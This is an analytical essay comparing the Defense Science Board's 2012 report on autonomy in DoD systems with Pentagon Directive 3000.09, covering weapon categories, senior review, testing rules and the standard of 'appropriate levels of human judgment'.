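# The Defense Science Board's autonomy reports and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

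## The Defense Science Board and its 2012 report on autonomy

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the leaders of the US Department of Defense on science and technology. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012), a report by one of the Board's task forces, urged the department to make more use of autonomy, meaning functions that a machine carries out without a person controlling each step. Four months later, on 21 November 2012, the department issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", its binding policy on weapons that can select and engage targets on their own. How closely the two documents are connected depends partly on what the Board advised and partly on what kind of body it is.

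The Defense Science Board's *History of the DSB* states that the department set up the Board in 1956 on the advice of the Hoover Commission, which had reviewed the organization of the federal government. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Charter* describes it as a "discretionary" committee, one that the Secretary of Defense chose to create, which works on specific tasks that officials assign. When the Department of Defense (2012) renewed the charter that April, it entitled the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary in charge of acquisition, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and, on request, other senior officials and commanders to the Board's advice. Any of them can follow the advice or set it aside. A notice at the front of the 2012 report states that its contents do not necessarily represent the department's official position.

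A directive gives orders to the offices it names, whereas a Board report only makes suggestions. According to the Department of Defense's *5025 01 Change Summary*, the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary establishes department policy in directives. The department's *DoDD Standards* reserve them for subjects that need direct oversight by one of those two officials, and limit them to setting policy, assigning responsibilities and delegating authority.

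When the Defense Science Board took up autonomy, the United States was using drones in combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and would soon use them in Libya, Somalia and Yemen. The Board counted 54 deployed unmanned systems in 2001 and nearly 8,000 in 2011. These systems needed a great many people, and by then the Air Force was calling the staffing of its unmanned aircraft its most critical personnel problem. Its crews flew the Predator, a surveillance aircraft later armed with missiles, over satellite links from as far as 7,000 miles away, while others watched the video and decided on strikes. "Autonomy" mostly meant autopilot functions, such as landing without a pilot at the controls, following a list of GPS points, and flying home when the radio link dropped.

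### The mandate and the dates

On 29 March 2010 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official responsible for developing and buying weapons, asked the Defense Science Board to form a task force under Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory. The memorandum, which the Board reprinted, set nine tasks. The task force was to review the technology and the services' plans, find openings for "more aggressive application of autonomy", consider what adversaries might do with it, anticipate new vulnerabilities and work out what testing would require. The Under Secretary also asked it to identify "systemic barriers", such as failures of imagination, current doctrine, habits carried over from manned aircraft, an uninformed industrial base and the department's own purchasing processes. From this work the task force was to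 produce a roadmap for realizing the battlefield potential of autonomous systems "as rapidly and efficiently as possible".

So the remit assumed that more autonomy was desirable. The task force could and did report dangers, but nobody had asked it whether a machine should ever choose its own targets, and none of its nine tasks mentioned the law of war.

The task force finished gathering information in October 2011 but was still writing in at least January 2012, since the report refers to that month's national defense strategy. The co-chairs signed their covering memorandum on 11 June 2012 and summarized the findings the same month in a slide briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012). The Board fully endorsed the report and forwarded it to the Under Secretary on 19 July.

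The Under Secretary received the report in July, but the public saw it later. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* described it as "released last week", which puts publication around the end of August. The law professor Jack Goldsmith drew attention to it on 12 September in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (Goldsmith, 2012), quoting the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who wrote that Steve Aftergood of the Federation had recently acquired it. The directive followed less than three months after the report's publication.

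### Why the department was underusing autonomy

The task force's main finding was that the department already had working autonomous functions that it was not using. Automated takeoff and landing, waypoint navigation, return to base after a lost link and path planning were all proven, but only some aircraft had them. The Defense Science Board gave the example of the small drones that soldiers carry, which often took two people to operate, one at the controls and one watching raw video. Software that would run on a laptop of the time could let one soldier oversee several drones part-time. The soldier would name a kind of object and an area to search, and the software would plan the flight path and flag likely finds.

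The task force blamed poor design, a lack of coordination among the services' research programs, and the rush to get systems into combat. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently needed drones and bomb-disposal robots, so the military deployed prototypes without spare parts, settled staffing plans or proper training. Troops often first learned to use a system in combat. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member and the Army took three, and no full simulator existed. Partly because of these problems, operators did not trust the machines to behave as intended, a further obstacle that Ackerman called unexpected in the passage Goldsmith quoted.

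According to the task force itself, they had some reason. It linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire, and cited among its sources a paper on the Patriot air-defense missile after the second Gulf War. It blamed "brittle" design, meaning systems that work well in the conditions their designers expected and break down outside them. The task force therefore called for more autonomy while judging the autonomy already in service fairly harshly.

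### The definition, and the case against levels

The Defense Science Board defines autonomy as a capability, or a set of them, that makes some action of a system "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing.'" Chapter 3 gives a shorter working definition, which counts any capability that people delegate to the machine. This is so broad that an office program for sorting imagery is autonomous in the same sense as a drone that lands itself. The task force traced the engineering use of the word to the fly-ball governor, a spinning device that regulated steam engines, and borrowed the principle of bounded rationality from Herbert Simon. Under that principle, a program can act only on the information it has, in the computing time available, with the algorithms it was given, so its designers determine how independent it is.

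The task force believed that the press and some military leaders pictured computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this picture was slowing adoption. It meant the definition to counter that picture, and stated that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" and that fully autonomous systems do not exist, any more than fully autonomous soldiers do.

Human supervision "at some level" does not mean that anybody approves a particular action a machine takes. The phrase covers both a pilot holding the controls and a commander who set the limits of a mission weeks earlier. The Defense Science Board described systems near both ends of this range, including "taskable agents", to which a person hands a whole mission before turning to other work, and a Navy program for undersea vehicles meant to run for more than 70 days without human interaction.

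The same worry about misperception led to the best-known recommendation, to abandon "levels of autonomy". The services had spent heavily on scales that rank a machine by how much it does without a person. Most of these scales derived from Thomas Sheridan's work for NASA. As the task force read him, Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. Later users had turned his scale into a development plan in which each level was a harder milestone than the last.

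The task force thought these scales misrepresented how missions run. Many functions operate at once, and the division of labor between person and machine differs from one function to the next and changes during the mission. Software may be holding a drone on course while a person decides what the camera should follow, so no single level describes the aircraft. The scales also led engineers to focus on what the computer could do next and neglect the displays that show an operator what the machine is doing and why. The services then had to add staff to make up for the gaps. Ranking autonomy by level also encourages people to imagine a highest level at which the machine has no limits, which was the fear the task force wanted to dispel.

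The Defense Science Board objected to levels of autonomy but still used a scale in its 2012 report. The report called autonomy a continuum from complete human control to high-level oversight, opened its discussion of testing with what happens as "the level of autonomy increases", and ranked space systems from limited to full autonomy. The objection is more convincing against discrete levels used as a design plan than against ordering machines by how much people have delegated to them.

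### The reference framework

The task force proposed a reference framework to replace levels of autonomy, calling it a "candidate" for the department to refine. Designers would examine a planned system from three views and explicitly decide, in each, what people and computers would do.

The cognitive echelon view sorts tasks by who needs them done. At the bottom, the pilot and sensor operator handle steering, sensors and the health of the vehicle. Above them, a section or team leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and above that, a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. Sorting tasks this way showed that nearly all existing autonomy served the bottom echelon, while commanders' staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, a job well suited to software.

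The mission dynamics view follows the same functions over the course of a mission. In the initiation phase, software can plan routes and handle takeoff, and people can specify how much authority they are delegating and its limits. During the main phase, software can watch for failures or changed circumstances that make the plan obsolete. At the end, it can sort the collected data, bring the vehicle home and land it. The division of work between people and software may change from phase to phase, so a fixed level of autonomy cannot describe it.

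The third view deals with side effects. The task force compared autonomy, which expands what a system can do, to a balloon that can burst if designers ignore any of five trade-offs. Murphy and Shields listed all five in their briefing, and chapter 3 of the full report adds examples, several from the Predator.

- Fitness sets optimal performance against resilience. An algorithm is optimal only for situations that its designers modeled, so the unintended consequence is brittleness. Planners had expected drones to fly about 20 reconnaissance orbits, an orbit being one continuous 24-hour patrol. Demand grew to 85 orbits with wider sensor coverage, beyond what the system could absorb, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol.
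- Plans set efficiency against thoroughness. Software saves computing effort by assuming that things are as expected. When they change, it may carry on with a dead plan, or notice the problem and fail to find a good replacement.
- Impact sets centralized against distributed action. Spreading decisions over many units lets each act at the right echelon, but coordinating them costs staff. Too much centralization has its own price, since commanders end up micromanaging single vehicles.
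- Perspectives set the local view against the global one. A close look at one place can hide the larger scene, and more sensors bring data overload and slower decisions. The Predator's growing output required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of its data reached soldiers on foot.
- Responsibility sets short-term against long-term goals. Divided well, the machine handles routine tasks and people attend to the mission. Divided badly, collaboration breaks down and costs rise. Handing takeoff and landing to the Predator itself could, on the task force's estimate, remove 30 percent of its operating costs.

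The Defense Science Board cited no source for these figures, so they are better taken as illustrations than as measurements. They are also all diagnoses made after the fact. The task force had no example of a program that had benefited from using the framework from the start, and it still listed a formal measure of brittleness, which it wanted for that purpose, among the tools to be developed.

### Testing and the recommendations

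No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it went to the field, though such realistic trials normally come before release. The immediate cause was wartime urgency, but the task force argued that the usual tests would have suited these systems poorly anyway.

In a traditional program, testers repeat a scripted trial, measure the response and compare it with a written specification, one requirement at a time. That works when the same input always produces the same output. Autonomous software reacts to what it senses, and it may meet too many different conditions to list. It might reach the same goal by different routes on two runs, and both routes could be acceptable even though neither is in the script. The Defense Science Board wanted testers to judge instead whether the system met the mission's goals, and to use models that predict its decisions and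 estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The board's example was Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and gave a confidence level with each answer.

The test ranges were also a problem. For safety, range staff confined a vehicle to a preset path, and if it strayed, they often aborted the test and sometimes destroyed the vehicle. An autonomous vehicle is meant to replan its own route, but doing so would make it look out of control.

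*Technology Horizons*, a 2010 Air Force study, called for "certifiable trust" through new verification methods. The task force agreed that certification had to change but doubted that anyone needed to prove how a system would behave across a near-infinite number of states. It thought unrecognized assumptions were the greater danger. It preferred continuous real-world trials, modeled on the driverless-car contests run by DARPA, the department's advanced research agency.

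The main recommendations went to these offices:

| Office | What the task force urged |
|---|---|
| The department as a whole | Abandon levels of autonomy and adopt the reference framework; recruit and keep experts in AI and software |
| Assistant Secretary for Research and Engineering, with the services | Run a coordinated research program, with challenge problems drawn from operations |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Create test methods suited to autonomy; have programs develop autonomy software separately from vehicles |
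| Joint Staff and the services | Use operational experience to generate requirements for autonomous systems |
| Each military service | Start at least one open software project; put autonomy into officer education, war games and training |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence community | Assess what adversaries have and intend to do with it |

### Lethal force

The report directed none of these recommendations to the department's policy office or its lawyers, and none set conditions for a weapon that selects its own targets. The report discusses lethal force elsewhere, but those passages do not all support the same conclusion.

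The report's plainest statement about human control of weapons appears in a list of ways to save manpower. The Defense Science Board argued that one operator could manage several aircraft, but said it would remain "essential to maintain a 'human in the loop'" for critical decisions such as weapons release. The remark takes up half a sentence, and the task force did not base a rule on it. It matched practice at the time, in which staff at an air operations center decided whether to kill a target that a drone crew had found.

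Chapter 2 leans toward delegation. The task force wrote that the main difficulties for ground robots in combat are crossing terrain and using force within the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire. It described the second as a higher-order cognitive skill that must stay within the commander's intent. It suggested that systems to which a commander could delegate "specific cognitive functions" would be an important milestone between remote control and autonomy. An appendix repeats the point and refers to managing "the delegation of these decisions", which is harder to read as leaving every decision to fire with a person. In both places the task force also pressed the department to consider autonomous ground combat systems for fighting an enemy's robots, and in the appendix it asked that their development be given priority.

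The Defense Science Board task force listed "overly restrictive rules of engagement" and legal issues around lethal strikes among the "self-imposed vulnerabilities" of US unmanned systems, but it did not name a rule it would change. It also thought the academic debate over whether robots could reason morally had done harm by raising distrust and distracting people from writing suitable rules of engagement. The task force focused instead on the professional ethics of the people who design, deploy and handle the machines. It added that designers were still responsible for preparing for surprises when their software was unpredictable.

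## The November 2012 directive and its rules

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It set conditions for a weapon that selects its own targets, which the task force had not done. The directive assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, with or without a crew aboard, and sets guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

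An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, gives accidental attacks on civilians and friendly forces as examples. It adds that a strike on an authorized target can be unintended, for instance if the two sides have negotiated a cease-fire since the authorization.

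### Three categories of weapon

A weapon's category depends mainly on who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Israel's Harpy drone is a long-standing example. In autonomous mode, it circles an area for up to nine hours, compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

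The directive treats human-supervised autonomous weapon systems as a subset of autonomous weapon systems. They select their own targets, but their operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Aegis system, which US Navy ships use against incoming missiles, can operate this way.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. With the Javelin missile, for example, a soldier chooses the target and the missile guides itself to it. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as a person decides which of them to engage.

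The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on tactics as well as hardware. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker, once switched on, will find only the targets they chose. The 2012 glossary also did not define a "specific target group". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original order still allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one.

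*Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), published on the political science blog *Duck of Minerva* within days of the directive's release, pointed out another gap. Only the supervised category includes the power to intervene, a fail-safe the department did not require of every autonomous weapon. The directive narrows this gap by requiring all covered weapons to give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but switching off a function may not halt an attack already under way.

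The directive leaves out several kinds of system altogether:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber systems for operations in cyberspace
- unarmed, unmanned platforms
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles
- mines and unexploded ordnance

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the later revision, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the first exclusion was there because other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, objected that this left out the Central Intelligence Agency, which was conducting its own drone strikes.

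### From proposal to approval

A US military service that wanted to build a drone like the Harpy in 2013 would have needed senior review, because the drone would choose and destroy radars without an operator supervising it. Any one of three changes to the drone's design or use would have removed the need for review.

If an operator chose the particular radar before launch, the drone would be semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force under the ordinary acquisition rules. If the drone jammed the radar instead of blowing it up, it would fall under the exemption that lets autonomous weapons use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The remaining exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend manned bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Those weapons may shoot at missiles or aircraft but may not select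 people as targets.

The service would have to submit the original design to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The directive listed what they had to confirm at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
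|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | The system, its interface, doctrine and training have demonstrated this |
| Timing | The weapon finishes an engagement in the time its commander intended, or else stops or asks for more input | No separate item |
| Safeguards | The design addresses failures and loss of control | Sufficient safeties, anti-tamper devices and information security are in place |
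| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it and switch functions on and off |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

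In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive any of these requirements except the legal review. Human Rights Watch called this a loophole within a loophole, since the directive did not define urgent need, and argued that only the legal review would then remain mandatory. That slightly overstates the waiver, which covers the requirements of the senior review. The general rules on testing and design appear elsewhere in the directive, and the waiver clause does not mention them.

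In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense wrote that either no program had combined the features that trigger a review or the department had granted waivers. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organization in the department had even tried to get a weapon through the review, and took this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding it was.

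Gaps in the 2012 directive may also explain the absence of reviews. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, described two in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated guide to the revised text. The original did not make clear which office should receive a request for review, and no step in the acquisition process required a program to check whether it needed one. A weapon could therefore have missed review because nobody checked, so the absence of reviews is weak evidence of rigor.

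### Testing, operators and lost links

The rules on testing and operators apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review. Each weapon must undergo "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic trials against adversaries who adapt. Testers must also analyze emergent behavior, which is behavior nobody anticipated that arises when the system operates in a complex environment.

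After a weapon passes its initial operational trials, any change requires a regression test, which checks whether new software has damaged safety features that used to work. The test must also identify new operating states and changes in the "state transition matrix", a table of how the system can move from one state to another. For example, a patch that let a gun go directly from tracking to firing would change the matrix without adding a state. Each new or revised state needs its own testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order a new trial of the whole system if the matrix changes. These rules suit conventional software better than machine learning, in which developers may retrain a model often. The CSIS analysis asked whether each retraining would send an approved weapon back through senior review, which the 2012 text did not specify.

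Human Rights Watch doubted that testers could recreate a battlefield with an adaptive enemy, and thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to prove that a weapon would protect civilians as the law requires in every circumstance. The department did not ask for such proof. It asked reviewers to look for testing "to a sufficient standard", given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and let them decide what was sufficient.

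The glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. It lists these causes, without claiming that the list is complete:

- human error, and failures in the interaction between people and machines
- malfunctions and software coding errors
- degraded communications
- enemy cyberattacks, or infiltration of the industrial supply chain
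- jamming, spoofing (feeding the system false signals) and decoys
- other enemy countermeasures or actions
- unanticipated situations on the battlefield

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch cited, observed that developers cannot control most of the causes of failure the directive lists, and thought this showed the weakness of the whole enterprise. Several of these causes also affect crewed weapons. The list supports strict limits on where and when to use an autonomous weapon more clearly than it supports never building one.

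The directive addresses some of the causes, those that lie with the operator, through the interface and training. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The services must certify that operators are trained in the system's capabilities and in the tactics for using it. The United States working paper connects these rules to studies of accidents in which Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft. Operator error was often the cause, and better training could have prevented it.

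If the communications link to an unmanned platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon degrades or is lost, the weapon must not start selecting targets itself, though it may still engage those an authorized operator has already selected. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an armed drone that an operator flies toward its target, which could continue to pursue a selected target after losing the link. The rule permits this, but would not permit the drone to look for another target if the first had gone.

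The directive has no equivalent rule about lost links for autonomous weapons, which by definition can work without an operator. The main limit on them is time. Like semi-autonomous weapons, they must complete an engagement within the period their commander and operators intended, or else break it off or seek further human input. Scharre noted that the original text did not also require a geographic limit.

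### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people, including senior officers, have wrongly taken this to mean that a person must approve every attack. The CSIS analysis quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones and said in 2021 that policy did not let the military take the human out of the loop. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same that year about lethal force against people. Allen replied that the department had no such requirement and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in its policy. Pelini's mistake had practical consequences, because Allen believed that the directive expressly exempted from senior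 review the kind of defensive system Pelini was responsible for.

Human Rights Watch had read the directive in a similar way in its 2013 review. It found a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" and described the policy as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, lasting up to ten years because the directive would expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it. On this reading, the directive restricts weapons to the listed uses, and senior approval waives that restriction. The text fits Allen's reading better, because it sets out a licensing procedure for weapons outside the list, which "must be approved". Still, if nobody ever applies for a license, the effect is close to a moratorium.

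It is harder to say what the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" does require. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains it as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of the weapon. The service repeated the point in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons. For example, a commander who studies an area, concludes that everything in it emitting a certain radar signal is a military target and sends a weapon to attack those emitters has exercised judgment, even though the weapon picks the individual radars.

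In 2013, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." It conceded that the right level was difficult to define at that stage, but argued that the department would have to do so if it pursued greater autonomy. Ten years later, it complained that the department had still not explained what an appropriate level is or who would determine it.

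The government replies that no single level of human judgment could be right in every case. In its 2018 working paper, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, reacts faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be more appropriate for it. The United States also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends controls every shot but exercises little, if any, judgment. Automation can also improve judgment by relieving operators of basic tasks and giving them more time to understand the situation.

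This distinction is also why American diplomats resisted "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty campaigners prefer. *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), an American opening statement at the UN talks, argued that the relationship between people and machines runs through the whole development and use of a weapon, not just the moment of attack.

The button example is a good argument against the view that a human in the loop is enough. It also raises a problem for the directive's own categories, because a weapon whose operator approves every target without thinking still counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The argument for flexibility explains why the department set no fixed level of human judgment, but it gives designers no way to recognize an inadequate level.

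The directive is more specific than Human Rights Watch suggested about who decides whether a weapon allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Three named officials decide this for weapons under senior review, and the services are responsible for design and training for the rest. But those officials had no published test to apply, and outsiders could not check their decisions. The working paper does not settle whether one person can supervise a dozen weapons.

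## What the directive shares with the 2012 report and what it leaves out

The task force's report and the directive came from different parts of the Pentagon. The Defense Science Board listed twelve task force members, including the two co-chairs. About half were academics, and the rest included retired senior officers and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The executive secretary, Navy Captain Dylan Schmorrow, came from the department's research and engineering office. Most of the 24 briefings came from the services, military laboratories and six contractors. Only one briefer, Dyke Weatherington, is listed under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and he described the acquisition office's unmanned programs. The lists of members and briefers include no one from the policy office or the general counsel's office.

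The policy office produced the directive, and its under secretary's abbreviation appears on the first page. Paul Scharre, who worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 according to his Just Security author biography, led the working group that wrote the text. His chapter on the directive names no other member, so he is the only known drafter to compare with the full roster for the Board's report. An acquisition official could have dealt with both groups. The acquisition under secretary's office had received the Board's report in July, and it very probably commented on the draft directive, because the directive gives the under secretary a vote in senior review and duties over testing. This is the most plausible way the report could have influenced the directive, but no known record shows that it happened.

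Scharre helped to draft the Defense Strategic Guidance of January 2012, according to USCC's *Paul Scharre Bio* (2023), published by a congressional commission on China. The task force cited that guidance in a passage about forces that can deploy quickly. The passage has nothing to do with weapons choosing targets.

Ashton Carter, who signed the directive as deputy secretary, was Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics from 2009 to 2011. That office commissioned the Board's study in March 2010, so he presumably knew of the study when he signed the directive. But his two roles are not evidence of where the directive's wording came from, because deputy secretaries sign policies that their staff have written, and Carter had left the acquisition post before the Board delivered its report.

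### What the calendar allows

The Board forwarded its report on 19 July 2012, and Carter signed the directive on 21 November. Scharre's chapter on the directive in *Army of None* (2018) does not mention the Board, when drafting began, or what prompted it. He describes the directive's aim as reducing the chance of "armed robots running amok".

The directive assigns duties to ten sets of officials, from the under secretaries to the combatant commanders. Four months would have been a short time to get that many offices to agree, so the working group probably started before July. In that case, the Board's report could have affected later drafts but not the decision to write a policy. The drafters could also have heard ideas before July from the task force, which had finished gathering information the previous October.

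The Department of Defense had not finalized the directive when the Board's report became public. The directive's reference list includes an instruction dated 26 September 2012, about a month after the report's publication. Adding it may have been a clerical update, because the directive cites the instruction only for the rule on when the directive itself must be renewed or expire.

The directive's reference list does not include the Board's report. This is weak evidence that the drafters had not read it, because all eight references are the department's own rules and memoranda, on subjects such as acquisition, training and the law of war. The drafters cited no studies, including any they had read.

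### The parallels

On four subjects the two documents ask for similar things. For each, the drafters had somewhere else to get the idea.

| Subject | 2012 report | Directive | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | New test methods, with success judged by the mission | Realistic trials against adaptive enemies, and research into new test methods | The Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010) |
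| Interfaces | Show users the basis for the machine's decisions | Be readily understandable and report the system's status | Research on the Patriot accidents |
| Training | Build operators' trust and confirm that fewer people are enough | Teach what the system can and cannot do | Patriot research; the department's 2011 unmanned systems roadmap |
| Causes of failure | Jamming, cyberattack, weak communications links | The same, plus spoofing, decoys and others | The roadmap; existing rules on information security |

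The report and the directive match most closely on testing. The Board urged the acquisition under secretary to create new techniques for developmental and operational testing. The directive makes the same official responsible for overseeing research priorities in weapon autonomy, including "the development of new methods" of verification and testing. Yet *Technology Horizons* had called for new verification methods two years earlier, and the task force cited that study. The choice of official is not distinctive either, since the acquisition office already ran the department's test technology programs.

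The interface rules are less alike than they first appear. Suppose a drone fails to flag a truck that its operator expected it to flag. The Board wanted an interface that would let the operator see why. The directive would be satisfied if the screen clearly showed the system's status and the operator knew how to switch its functions on and off. Knowing the status helps an operator stop a malfunction, but it may not reveal that the system is working normally from an outdated assumption, which is one of several kinds of failure the task force described.

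The report and the directive also emphasize different things in training. The task force wanted courses that would "explicitly build trust" and test whether the promised savings in staff were real. The directive stresses the limits of a system's autonomy, including what an enemy might do to the system. But the task force also listed excessive trust among the warning signs of a badly designed system.

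The supply chain is the most specific cause of failure that the two documents share. The task force warned that commercial processors expose unmanned vehicles to cyber weaknesses in the global supply chain, and the directive lists enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. But the task force admitted that it lacked the resources to examine cybersecurity thoroughly. Drafters who wanted advice on the subject had better sources, including the department's 2002 information-security directive, which they cited repeatedly. They could have taken other items from the roadmap, which, according to the task force, included communications and training among its seven challenges for unmanned systems.

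The two documents also treat a lost communications link differently. The task force saw dependence on links as a weakness that more autonomy on board would reduce. An aircraft that could detect a threat, a malfunction or a change of target and replan its own mission would cope better when the enemy jammed its signals. The directive instead limits autonomy when the link fails, by barring a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets. An aircraft could still satisfy both documents by replanning its route and holding its fire.

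### The departures

The directive sorts weapons into categories only months after the Board told the department to abandon levels of autonomy, but these categories avoid much of what the task force disliked about levels. A level of autonomy describes a whole machine, often for a whole mission. The directive's categories depend on who performs one function, selecting and engaging targets. Its approval rules also depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the same hardware can require approval for one use and not for another. This approach is fairly close to the task force's view that people and machines divide the work function by function.

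The report and the directive still use "supervision" differently. The task force insisted that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. In the directive, only some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning that an operator can halt an attack, and an exemption depends on this. Had the directive adopted the Board's usage, it would have needed another word for that kind of control.

The drafters appear to have based the exemptions from senior review on weapons the Pentagon already had, which is a simpler explanation than the influence of the Board's report. Scharre, who helped draft the directive, writes that the three exempt kinds of weapon matched existing practice: homing munitions, defensive systems such as Aegis, and electronic jammers. Bob Work, who was deputy secretary from 2014 to 2017, gave a similar account in 2019. He told C4ISRNET, a trade publication, that the directive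 described the weapons the department had in 2012, when its only non-lethal autonomous weapon was the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a jammer. Work overstated the point when he added that the directive pertained only to existing weapons, since senior review exists for new ones.

The two documents are harder to reconcile on regression testing. The task force thought autonomous software would be especially difficult for agencies used to "full-path regression testing", in which testers check every requirement along every route through the program. The directive requires a narrower regression test, centered on safety features and new operating states, but it assumes that engineers can list those states. The task force doubted that anyone could list all the conditions an autonomous system would meet or all its responses to them.

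The directive differs from the report in spirit most obviously on senior review. The task force listed the department's failure to move advanced capabilities onto vehicles aggressively as one of its "self-imposed vulnerabilities", and attributed that failure mostly to worries about maturity, robustness and effectiveness. The directive made such worries the criteria for approval.

In practice the two policies rarely conflict. The Board mainly wanted automatic landing, route planning, fault detection and software that sorts imagery. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, and adding automatic landing to an armed drone would not change who picks its targets. The policies do conflict over the autonomous ground combat systems that the task force wanted the department to consider for fighting enemy robots. A machine that chose other machines as targets and attacked them with lethal weapons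 would not qualify for any exemption, because it would be attacking rather than defending a base or vehicle, so all three senior officials would have to approve it twice.

The directive omits two of the Board's main proposals. One is open software, by which the task force meant code that the government owns and can upgrade without buying a new vehicle or returning to the original contractor. This is a purchasing matter, so a weapons policy could reasonably leave it out. However, the directive slows such upgrades for weapons, because each change after the initial operational trials requires more testing.

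The absence of the reference framework matters more. The directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't say how to work out what is appropriate. Under the framework, they would have had to write down what the person decides and what the computer does for each task, phase of the mission and rank of user. Frank Kendall, who as acquisition chief was one of the three reviewing officials, later raised the problem with Scharre, asking whether human intervention should come when lethal force is used or earlier, when people accept the rules for identifying something as hostile. He had no answer. The framework would not have given him one, but it would have shown him which option a particular design used.

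### A Patriot battery under the directive

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Scharre mentioned these incidents in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, as examples of accidents with automated air defenses. The task force cited a paper on the Patriot by John Hawley and Anna Mares when it warned about friendly fire.

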